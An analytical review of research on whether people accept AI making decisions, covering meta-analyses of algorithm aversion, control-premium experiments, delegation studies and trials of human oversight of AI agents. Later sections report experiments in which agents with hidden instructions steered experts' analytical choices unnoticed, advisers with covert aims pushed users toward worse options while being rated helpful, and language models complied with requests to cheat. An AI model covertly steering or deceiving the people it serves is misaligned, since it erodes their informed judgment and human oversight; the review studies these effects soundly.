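Two of the teams examined how much the AI does on its own, and they reached similar conclusions. Li and colleagues distinguish AI that carries out a decision with little or no human intervention from AI that gives advice people can reject. After adjusting for other features of the experiments, they found that acceptance was 0.335 lower for AI that acts. (They describe this as advice being "9.36% more likely to be accepted", but the formula gives a 59% chance that a random score for AI that advises is higher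 than a random score for AI that acts. The 9.36 is the number of percentage points above 50%.) Zehnle and colleagues sorted systems by autonomy and found an average of −0.28 for extensive autonomy and −0.05 for limited autonomy, though the second figure could easily be zero. Poll respondents, who had no bonus at stake, made the same distinction between help and control.

People's responses to AI vary with the subject of the decision, roughly as the polls would suggest. In the results from Zehnle and colleagues, responses averaged −0.12 in operations and management, −0.40 in social welfare and −0.45 in law and public safety. They also varied with the human alternative, averaging −0.27 when AI was compared with an expert and 0.01 when it was compared with a non-expert. This difference helps to explain the results of Logg and colleagues, whose human advisers were mostly ordinary participants.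 The expert comparison is the relevant one for courts, clinics and welfare offices.

People accept AI more readily when it performs better, but this does not always overcome their preference for human judgment. Zehnle and colleagues found averages of −0.53 where the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 where the two were equal and −0.11 where the AI was better. Li and colleagues likewise found much higher acceptance where people saw the AI as more capable. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues split the experiments at the midpoint of the ratings for AI capability and the need for personal treatment. The average was still −0.36 where AI seemed capable but personal treatment seemed necessary. This fits the answers of people who told the Collective Intelligence Project that AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than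 humans.

### Whether behaviour is kinder to AI than attitudes are

If people routinely treated AI better than they talked about it, polls would exaggerate future resistance. The three teams disagree on whether that happens.

Li and colleagues compared 127 effects for attitudes with 160 for behaviour. The averages were −0.122 and −0.174, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.738). In their full model, which adjusts for 21 other features of the experiments, acceptance was 0.266 lower in behavioural measures, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Qin and colleagues also report that appreciation of AI is stronger in attitudes than in behaviour.

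Zehnle and colleagues argue in their summary that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it, and that effects shrink as experiments come closer to real life. *Descriptive Statistics* gives that claim only weak support.

| Feature of the experiment | d where present | d where absent | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome is a behaviour | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
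| Incentives tied to participants' answers | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Takes place in the field | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.80 |

None of the differences is reliable, and the one for field settings is in the opposite direction from the claim. At most, behaviour in these experiments was slightly more favourable to AI, by an amount that could be due to chance.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counts as behaviour. Li and colleagues include intentions to use AI, which are questionnaire answers much like those in a poll. Zehnle and colleagues used two classifications. Under one, 131 effects were "behavioural responses", with an average of −0.22. Under the other, only 67 effects had a behavioural outcome, with an average of −0.14. The narrower group presumably leaves out intentions, which would make it the better guide to what people do, though it is also small.

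Zehnle and colleagues divide attitudes into feelings about AI, which averaged −0.31, and judgments of its competence, which averaged −0.11. Behavioural responses fell in between, so whether behaviour looks more favourable to AI than attitudes do depends on the mix of feeling and competence questions. In experiments published from 2020 onwards, competence judgments averaged 0.02, feelings −0.17 and behavioural responses −0.19. People in those experiments judged the AI about as competent as a human but still felt and acted slightly against it. Zehnle and colleagues' conclusion that aversion has come close to zero in recent years therefore describes people's judgments of AI's competence better than their willingness to use it.

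In the full model, Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.360 higher where participants could earn extra for doing well. Experiments on behaviour are a natural place to offer such bonuses, so comparing behaviour and attitudes at the same level of incentive may remove something that normally comes with behaviour. Moving from an unpaid attitude question to a choice with money at stake changes both the measure and the incentive. Adding the two estimates gives a net effect of −0.266 + 0.360, or about +0.09, which is tiny and probably within the margin of error but has the opposite sign to the headline result. The combined figure is more useful than the −0.266 alone for predicting what people do when money is at stake.

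A deeper problem is that these comparisons are between different experiments with different people. One team might measure trust in an AI doctor, and another might measure bets on airline traffic. Statistical adjustment can account for differences that researchers recorded, such as whether the task was a moral one, but not for the rest. It also can't show whether the people who spoke against AI were the ones who avoided it, which would require measuring both what people said and what they did in the same experiment.

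Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to robots were the most hostile of all, at −0.83, though this estimate rests on only 13 effects. Qin and colleagues, however, found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. The two teams read much the same literature, so their sharp disagreement shows how fragile such comparisons can be. A modest difference between attitudes and behaviour should therefore not carry much weight in a forecast.

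"Behaviour" in these studies often means a choice about an invented situation, sometimes with a small bonus attached. Of the 287 effects that Li and colleagues collected, 7 came from real-world settings and the rest from hypothetical scenarios. Zehnle and colleagues had 21 field effects out of 440. This evidence can't show that people who reject AI in polls will embrace it in practice. It also gives no sign that polls greatly overstate resistance, since the average for behaviour is close to the average for attitudes in every unadjusted comparison.

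### Experiments from before capable language models

Most of these experiments concern much weaker technology than people use today. The supplement by Qin and colleagues lists no article later than 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until November of that year. The publications that Zehnle and colleagues analysed date from 2002 to 2023, although they label their latest period "2020–2025". Li and colleagues classed 250 of their 287 effects as being about specialist AI, built for one kind of task, and the other 37 as being about general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT.

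Participants often only read that an algorithm had produced a number, or imagined that software would screen their job application, and never dealt with a working system. The model in the 2015 studies was a statistical formula, and the algorithm in the weight-guessing experiment was an average. Both could only supply forecasts, not explain them or respond to objections.

Attitudes became less negative over the period. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.42 for attitudes in experiments published from 2015 to 2019, and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. Behavioural responses changed less, from −0.32 to −0.19. Li and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.02 for each later year of publication. At that rate, a gap of 0.15 would take seven or eight years to close. These comparisons are between different sets of experiments, so some of the change could be due to researchers choosing different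 tasks.

Comparisons between countries don't clearly support growing familiarity as an explanation. Qin and colleagues found more aversion in countries with high levels of education and internet use, while Li and colleagues found somewhat higher acceptance in English-speaking countries than elsewhere.

Today's AI agents have two features that had opposite effects on acceptance in these experiments. They are far more capable than the systems that participants judged, and Li and colleagues estimated that a perceived advantage over humans raised acceptance by 0.475 (though only 21 effects involved such an advantage). They also act on their own, which lowered acceptance by 0.335. These estimates suggest that people will become more willing to take advice from AI as it improves, but whether they will become more willing to let it act without them is harder to predict. The 2015 studies give a reason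 for caution about expecting either change, because an agent that works for months on somebody's behalf will make mistakes that its user can see.

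## Experiments on what keeping control is worth to people

People who turn down a better forecaster may not realize it is better, or they may know and still want to decide for themselves. Proof of an AI system's accuracy could persuade people who misjudged it, but not people who value deciding for its own sake. To tell these explanations apart, economists ask people what they believe, then offer them a choice in which keeping control costs money by their own estimates. They call the amount people give up to keep control the *control premium*.

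### Paying to rely on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, paired people who were about to take a quiz. Each participant looked briefly at the questions in her own quiz and her partner's, and estimated the chance that each would answer correctly. She then made a series of choices between two bets, one paying $20 if she answered a particular question correctly and the other paying $20 if her partner correctly answered a different one. The screen showed her estimates, which she had no reason to distort because she had made them before hearing about the bets.

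If participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves half the time with accurate beliefs, and in 56.4% of decisions with their actual, somewhat overconfident beliefs. They actually bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions.

Each percentage point of chance in a $20 bet is worth 20 cents. Suppose a participant gives herself a 50% chance of answering her question and gives her partner a 55% chance. The bet on herself is worth $10 on average and the bet on her partner $11, so backing herself costs a dollar. In a working paper from 2012, Owens and colleagues put the average premium at between $0.62 and $1.19, or 8% to 15% of what participants earned on average from the bets. Someone with the higher premium would pay the dollar, and someone with the lower one would back her partner. (The lower figure assumes a premium of zero for anyone who never gave up money for control.)

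Participants varied a lot around this average. Of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule, 18 paid for control by the stricter count, with an average premium of $3.02. Six paid to avoid control. The other 45 never paid either way, but most of those who faced a tie between the two bets bet on themselves every time. So a large group liked control when it was free, and about a quarter would pay a fair amount for it, but participants almost always took the better bet when the chances differed by more than 20 percentage points.

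This is a limited kind of control, because both partners answered their own questions either way and the choice only settled whose answer counted for pay. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) studied the power to decide more directly. A participant in the role of a boss could choose a project and put in effort, or leave both to a subordinate. The boss stated the least effort from the subordinate that would make delegating worthwhile. At that level of effort, keeping control and delegating seemed equally good to the boss. Each option amounted to a lottery over money, and the boss later valued the same lotteries with no power attached. If the lottery that came with control was then worth less than the one that came with delegating, the boss had given up the difference for the right to decide, as most participants did.

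### Keeping a decision from an algorithm

In both of those experiments, people who gave up control handed it to another person. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) offered them an algorithm instead. Fifty participants chose between pairs of coloured shapes. In one block a correct choice won £10, and in another a wrong choice lost £10. No rule connected the shapes to the outcomes, so participants were right half the time. After 120 practice rounds, they could hand each new choice to the algorithm, whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen.

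Participants kept the choice in 47% of the gain rounds where the algorithm would have earned them more. They made the opposite mistake, handing over when the algorithm would have earned them less, in only 5%. Overconfidence explains little of this. Participants thought they were right 57% of the time, and when the researchers recalculated using each person's belief about their own accuracy, people still kept control in 44% of the rounds where they should have handed it over.

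The average participant was as likely to delegate as not when the algorithm offered £8.15 per round, a premium of £3.15 over the £5 that participants could expect from their own choices. A free algorithm would have had to be right about 82% of the time to reach that point, compared with 50% for the participant. In the loss block, the premium was £4.18, and a free algorithm would have had to be right about 92% of the time.

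Adjusting for people's own beliefs makes these figures comparable with the quiz bets.

| Experiment | Who decides otherwise | Amount at stake | Average premium | Premium in percentage points of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | Another participant | $20 | $0.62 to $1.19 | 3 to 6 |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, gains | An algorithm | £10 | £2.50 | 25 |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, losses | An algorithm | £10 | £3.53 | 35 |

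The premium was at least four times as large in the shape experiment. This difference can't be confidently attributed to the algorithm, because the tasks differed in other ways. Quiz participants only had to notice which of two chances, shown side by side, was higher, while shape participants had to combine a success rate with a fee repeatedly. Some may have kept choosing for themselves to avoid the calculation. Picking a shape may also be more fun than watching a screen that says an adviser is choosing. Neither number is a reliable estimate of how much people value control in hospitals or banks.

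Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that people knew keeping control was costing them money. On average, participants' estimates of how well they had delegated matched their actual performance. But individual errors can cancel out in an average, and the correlation between a person's estimate and their performance was modest (0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains). Keeping too much control also cost a typical participant only around 70p, because pay depended on the average of ten rounds.

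### A small power to correct

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who ran the 2015 studies of algorithm aversion, later examined how much control people need if they want it for its own sake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they asked 288 people in a university laboratory to estimate how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could base a bonus of up to $5 on their own estimates or on a statistical model's. They knew that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

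Some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged. Others could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, or all 20 by up to 10 points. Another experiment, with 816 people online, reduced the permitted change to 5 points and then to 2.

| Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 points each | not tested | 68% |
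| Up to 5 points each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 points each | 76% | 71% |
| Any amount, for half the forecasts | 73% | not tested |

The model's share rose by 21 percentage points when control went from none to 2 points, and by another 3 when it went from 2 points to 10, though the second increase could easily be due to chance.

Complete freedom to change the model's forecasts didn't add much either. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, saw how they had done, and chose a method for ten more. Among people who could change the model's forecasts by any amount, 51% chose to keep their assigned method, compared with 53% of those who could change them by up to 10 points. The two groups were about equally satisfied.

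A change of 2 points does almost nothing about an average error of 17.5, so the wish to fix the model's mistakes can't be the main reason. People with a limit of 2 points moved the forecasts by only 1.3 on average, even though those with a limit of 10 moved them by 5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted *some* control over the result and cared little about having more. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* offers a related explanation, that people like to be the author of an outcome, in which case even a tiny edit would make the forecast partly their own.

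In a lasting arrangement, a small power of correction, such as letting an official shift a benefit award by a few percent, might satisfy much of the wish for control while the AI system in effect makes the decision. It might also reduce accuracy little, if at all. In the third experiment, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 points had an average error of 17.9, close to the 18.2 of people who left it alone. The average error was 20.3 for people who adjusted without limit and 24.5 for people who used only their own judgment.

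Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the basic result with a different forecasting task. People were also indifferent to the size of their power when the experiment limited how many forecasts they could overrule instead of how far they could move each one. In another of the group's experiments, with 2,014 people, letting participants adjust forecasts by 5 points raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%. When the forecasts came from another participant, the same power raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%. A little control increased the use of both sources by a similar amount, but most people still refused the human forecaster. If people start out strongly opposed to AI in some role, as many do for parole decisions, being able to make small corrections may leave most of them opposed.

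The power participants had in these experiments was small but real, since every permitted adjustment took effect and counted towards the bonus. None of the experiments tested a sham power, such as a button that did nothing or an appeal that always failed. People who lived under a sham arrangement for decades would have time to find out that their corrections never changed anything. Participants also held the power themselves, over forecasts that affected only their own pay. A loan applicant might take little comfort from knowing that a bank officer can adjust the result.

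One finding suggests that having control might make people more willing to give it up later. In the third experiment, 30% of people who could adjust the model in the first round chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of people who had to accept its forecasts from the start. Some of the difference may be because the people without control never made their own forecasts, so they hadn't seen how badly they would have done.

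### Handing over effort, losses and blame

Experiments on control premiums mostly gave people choices that didn't weigh on their conscience, about quizzes and shapes, but there are some decisions people would rather not make. Earlier research had found that people delegate too little to one another because it means giving up power. In *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) found that people were more willing to delegate to AI than to another person, especially when the decision could bring losses.

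*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) compared people's willingness to delegate a moral choice to an AI and to another person. The 5,639 participants chose between two real donations, $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to a delegate, which was an AI for some and another participant for others. They had no information about how the delegate would decide.

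In the first study, with 800 mostly student participants, 17% delegated the decision when the delegate was an AI and 7% when it was a person. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the corresponding shares were 28% and 18%. People who say in polls that moral decisions belong to humans might still hand one to a machine. But in every condition, roughly 70% or more of participants kept the decision, even though it did not affect their own pay and they could have handed it off immediately.

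Losses may not affect how often people delegate. Half of the student sample chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy, and they delegated to AI about as often as people who chose which donation to make (16% against 18%). Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also found no difference in delegation between gains and losses. Difficulty seems to matter more. In the larger study, 17% of people who found the decision very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult. However, people rated the difficulty after they had chosen, so some may have justified delegating the decision by calling it difficult.

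Hüholt and Szech also asked some participants what they would do if no donation followed, which is close to comparing a poll answer with a real choice.

| Delegate | Delegated, hypothetical decision | Delegated, real decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Another participant | 20.7% | 15.9% |

Delegation to AI was about 4 percentage points higher when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical, while delegation to people was about 5 points lower. Avoiding effort could explain the rise for AI, since people who kept a hypothetical decision never had to make it, but it can't explain why delegation to people fell.

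Hüholt and Szech think that people hand over decisions to AI to shed responsibility, then exaggerate its abilities to justify doing so. Participants did rate AI's moral ability higher when they could delegate a real decision to it (2.81 out of 5) than a hypothetical one (2.63), and ratings of a human delegate showed no such difference. The shift is small, though, and both averages are below the midpoint of the scale. When students explained their choice in their own words, more of those who delegated to AI said it would decide better (44%) than said they wanted to hand over responsibility (19%). Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. Either AI users were rationalising, as the researchers suspect, or many of them simply thought the AI would choose well.

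Blame may matter more for what people ask a machine to do than for whether they use one. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people report ten die rolls that only they could see, and paid them one cent per point. Participants who reported the rolls themselves were honest in 95% of cases. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they gave their instructions. When they had to specify which number to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they picked example reports for the machine to learn from, about 50% did. The share fell to about 15% when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them benefit from a lie without explicitly asking for one.

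The researchers then let 801 people choose whether to delegate. They expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, since vaguer methods offered better cover for cheating. About half delegated regardless of the method. This casts some doubt on the idea that people seek out machines to escape blame, at least when only a few cents are at stake.

Köbis and colleagues then used language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took written instructions. People didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more over die rolls than they asked human agents to, but when they asked for full cheating, the machines were far more likely to comply. After doing the task themselves and delegating it to both kinds of agent, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future. This is a stated preference, but it is based on experience, and the task was dull enough that one might have expected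 people to prefer delegating it.

In a 2024 study by Freisinger and Schneider, described by Hüholt and Szech, participants imagined a decision about layoffs. Interviews showed that people delegated the decision to AI mainly to be relieved of responsibility, while those affected by it preferred a human to decide. Managers and officials may thus welcome an arrangement that the people under it resent, and records of how often organisations use AI would mostly reflect what the managers want.

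### When the AI is plainly better

Few of these experiments involve an AI known to be much better than the person. The charity choice had no agreed right answer, and reporting a die roll takes no skill. The shape experiment comes closest, because participants could see the algorithm's success rate. They still put a premium on control when the algorithm was clearly better, but they gave up control if its advantage was large enough. They delegated in about half the rounds where delegating paid more and in almost none where it didn't. In the quiz bets, people also stopped paying for control once the price got high enough.

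AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023) similarly reports on a Radboud University study in which people were quite willing to accept algorithms' decisions about matters such as health and money if they expected to benefit. So in private matters, a large enough benefit will probably outweigh most people's wish for control, particularly if they keep a small say in the decision.

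These experiments didn't measure whether the premium grows with the stakes, which affects how large an advantage an AI agent would need before people gave up control. Someone who gives up a dollar to control a $20 bet might give up a dollar to control a $10,000 investment, or might give up $500. If the premium stays at a few dollars, people will hand over control once an agent saves them more than that. If it stays at 5% of the stakes, an agent would need an advantage of that size in every important decision, and it might not have one over a strong human expert. Participants who paid for control in the quiz bets gave up about 15% of the prize on average, so some people would require a much larger advantage than others.

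## Studies that measure words and conduct in the same people

The most direct way to find out whether words predict conduct is to ask people what they want and then record what they do. Psychologists have done this for decades with exercise, contraception and other behavior, and have found that words are generally a fair guide. The few similar studies of AI suggest that words are a less reliable guide to how people use it. People's preferences about the source of advice hardly affected whether they took it. In one trial, an AI agent determined most of the decisions that experts later justified, and the experts usually didn't mention the agent.

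### How well words usually predict conduct

In *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995), the psychologist Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies that had measured people's attitudes first and their behaviour later. The average correlation was 0.38. At that correlation, if half of a group favours something and half of the group goes on to do it, 69% of those in favour do it, and so do 31% of those against.

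Intentions predict behavior better than attitudes do. Paschal Sheeran's *Intention–Behavior Relations*, a 2002 review of 422 studies, found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behavior. In the same imaginary group, about three quarters of the people who intend to act would do so, and so would about a quarter of those who don't intend to.

Most poll questions about AI and final decisions ask about attitudes, so 0.38 is the more relevant figure, though it may be too high for these polls. Kraus found a stronger link between attitudes and behavior when people had formed their attitudes through direct experience, and few poll respondents have knowingly had an AI system decide whether they got parole or a loan.

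Sheeran also looked at where the predictions went wrong. In the typical study, 47% of people who intended to do something failed to do it, while only 7% of people with no such intention did it anyway. That suggests a forecaster should take refusals seriously, but these studies concerned things like exercise and cancer screening, which people can avoid by doing nothing. Avoiding AI can take work, for example when a bank runs software on every application. Checking an AI system's output takes work too, so an intention to check is a lot like an intention to exercise.

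A correlation between intentions and behaviour also doesn't show how much behaviour changes when people's intentions are changed. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), by Thomas Webb and Sheeran, combined 47 experiments that had shifted people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. A person from the treated group had a 68% chance of having stronger intentions than a person from the control group, but only a 60% chance of scoring higher on the behaviour. If a scandal or an advertising campaign moves public opinion about AI, conduct will probably move about half as far.

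### Preferring an adviser and taking its advice

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events with the help of advice. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. When the second study added a hybrid of the two as an option, participants preferred it on both subjects.

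None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. People paid attention mainly to how far the advice lay from their own first estimate and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

The compatibility principle can't easily explain this, because the preference and the advice concerned the same kind of forecast. The actions did differ, though, and preferring one source doesn't determine how people use a number already on the screen. A preference might matter more earlier, when people decide whom to ask. Someone who dislikes AI advice may never open a chatbot, but these participants received the advice anyway.

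*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2024) let some participants choose how their AI adviser was built. The 216 British participants made medical diagnoses and predicted football results, earning 20 pence for each correct answer. They gave an answer, saw a statistical model's advice and could then change their answer. The models differed in *feature selection*, the choice of which facts a model uses. An expert chose the facts for one model, an algorithm for another, and the two together for a third.

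The 109 participants who could choose among the three methods picked the combination most often and the algorithm alone least often. The researchers randomly assigned the other 107 to a method, and these participants relied on the advice equally whichever method had produced it. Participants who chose their method didn't rely on the advice any more than those who were assigned one.

Kornowicz and Thommes call this a remarkable difference between stated preferences and actual usage. More precisely, it is a difference between choosing a system and using it, because the first group's choice determined which model would advise them. The experiment also compares two groups, so it can't show whether a particular person who insisted on an expert would have ignored the algorithm.

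Even so, participants in both studies preferred a mix of human and machine, as Quinnipiac's respondents did when asked about medical scans. That preference had no visible effect on how closely participants followed the advice they received. Advertising an AI system's human experts may therefore attract more customers without changing how closely they follow its advice.

People's words predicted their conduct much better in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, where written instructions predicted later choices almost as well as past choices did. This is probably because an instruction such as "avoid anything with a chance of losing money" specifies what an agent should pick, while a preference for human advisers concerns only the source of advice and leaves open what to do when an algorithm makes a good point. Participants didn't have to say how much control they wanted to keep, so the experiment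 doesn't show that a general wish for human control would predict conduct as well.

### Trusting an AI and planning to check it

For *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) recruited 56 people from the Politecnico di Milano, most of them computer science students. Each participant watched seven short clips of everyday activities and answered a question about each, such as what happened after a person held a blanket. They then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of these answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while others were the correct answers labelled as AI output. Some participants in a later group also saw deliberate mistakes.

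After each clip, participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4 and said how they would handle a similar video in future. The 392 answers break down as follows.

| Trust rating | Would reject AI help | Would use AI and check it | Would delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 88 | 84 | 3 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Trust and willingness to delegate correlated at 0.52. But in 172 of the 217 trials (79%) with a trust rating of 3 or 4, participants would have kept some control, mostly by checking the output. Even at the highest rating, fewer than half would have delegated fully, and at low ratings almost none would have. A survey of trust may therefore be better at identifying people who won't hand over a task than people who will.

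But nobody in this study delegated anything. Participants described what they would do with a future video, and their answer had no effect on the next trial. The 0.52 is a correlation between two sets of statements, and the 79% is a share of stated intentions. Checking requires watching the video, which takes more effort than promising to check. If these intentions resemble the ones in Sheeran's review, people would fail to act on many of them. Chiatti and colleagues recognise the problem and propose recording what people hand over, inspect and take back while they work.

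Participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust didn't rise. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation grew by about 22% with each clip, or roughly threefold from the first clip to the seventh. The true increase could be anywhere from 2% to 45% per clip, and the cause could just as easily be boredom as familiarity. If the increase is real, people's conduct can change while their answers to the usual survey question about trust stay the same.

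Half of the participants saw an editable diagram of the AI system's interpretation of the video. They were far more willing to delegate than the others, even after adjusting for trust, though the groups were small and the size of the effect is very uncertain. Sixteen of the 28 who saw the diagram changed something in it. The result resembles experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people accepted a model much more readily once they could adjust it slightly. The diagram didn't reliably make people's willingness to delegate match their trust.

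### Experts who followed a coin flip

Asking people how much control they have over an AI system assumes that they know. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested whether professionals do in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The paper starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave data on an invented farming cooperative to 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members. The practitioners had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code.

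The job involved four analytical decisions that had no single right answer, followed by the recommendation itself. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
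| Farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, falsify nothing and switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it.

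On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip determined that side, so analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it 50% of the time. Suppose the agent's arguments decided some share of the choices, and the analysts would have made the rest the same way regardless. Half of the rest would match the agent's side by chance. The agent's arguments would then have decided about 72% of the choices, with another 14% matching by chance and 14% going against the agent.

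The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller and could have been due to chance. But the four earlier decisions shaped the estimate behind that recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from only the sides chosen by coin flip for those four decisions, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs repeating, though it is what one would expect if the measure and the method affect the answer.

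The analysts' own accounts reflected little of this. Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Some analysts may have known they were going along with the agent, so the 15% figure is weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks. People justifying a decision normally give reasons, and an analyst who got an argument from a colleague might not name the colleague either. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions correctly, and nearly half didn't rate the recommendation as more their own.

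Other results are harder to explain that way. Cornelißen reports that nobody suspected the agent of having an assigned side, and that analysts who followed it every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. Analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

Most of the influence seems to have involved no disagreement. In 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdagdelen and colleagues suspect that many analysts had no opinion at that point. This explains how people can defer without noticing, since someone with no view just agrees to a sensible suggestion and doesn't lose an argument they would be likely to remember.

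Some deference to the agent may also have been reasonable, because it prevented many mistakes, though its leanings came with its help. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, compares these analyses with others done without AI. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses without AI and 6% of those with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The same report says that neither experience nor expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect.

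The trial has limits besides its size. Ordinary agents don't receive secret orders to argue one side, and the data were artificial. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third of them had two years of experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. But agents favor some options even when nobody tells them to. When the researchers ran the agent without instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so it would push thousands of analysts in the same direction if they all used it.

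The trial makes both what people say and what they do less reliable for predicting what they would accept. An analyst could tell a pollster that humans should make the final decision, work like this every day, and see no contradiction. The 86% doesn't show that the analysts preferred to let AI decide, because they didn't see themselves as choosing between their own judgment and the agent's. At most, it suggests that people wouldn't resist this kind of arrangement as long as they didn't notice the agent's influence. It doesn't show whether they would object after learning about the coin flips, and somebody would probably tell them if the arrangement lasted for decades.

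### What careful people catch

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) is more reassuring about experts. Twenty professionals with varying data science experience used the same AI agent on a test that a large American company gives to job applicants, and thought aloud as they worked. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts finished less of it but were more likely to break the task into parts and scrutinise the agent's output.

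The two results are compatible. Expertise helps people find the error in an invalid solution. But neither yield per hectare nor yield per unit of cost is an error, so an expert can check every line of code and still end up with the measure the agent favored. Professional review of AI work could therefore be quite good at stopping errors but poor at stopping an agent from setting the direction.

People also failed to recognize influences on their judgment before AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents' judgments as much as they swayed those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property and their own judgment.

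A feeling of ownership may depend more on how much people do than on how much they decide. Pavlick (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. Tasks felt like their own when they had led, revised or rewritten the work, but not when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. The analysts in Anthropic's trial spent an hour asking for calculations and writing up results, which could explain why half of them felt the recommendation was theirs. Keeping people busy might satisfy their wish for control even if they have little control.

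The analysts' options were all defensible, so deferring did no obvious harm. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which some options were worse by design. The 233 participants rated four possible responses to an ordinary problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or coping with a fight with a close friend, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral. Others had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and some of these also used established persuasion techniques.

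The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that people preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight. For the financial problems, 86.8% of participants called the simpler of the two harmful advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. For the emotional problems, the figures were 86.5% and 87.2%. Participants seem to have sensed a little of what was wrong with the harmful adviser on the financial problems, but almost nothing on the emotional ones.

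Endorsement by people who have lived with an arrangement calls for caution, because they can report only what they noticed. It should still be better evidence than a poll about a hypothetical, since it comes from experience. A high approval rating for an AI adviser would count for more if someone had also independently checked how its users' decisions turned out.

### How far small samples and single tasks go

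With fifty participants, the margin of error around Anthropic's 86% is about ten percentage points even if each analyst's four decisions count as a single observation, so the figure is still far above 50%. Testing other tasks would make that result more convincing than adding participants would, especially tasks in the analysts' own field, where they would more often arrive with an opinion.

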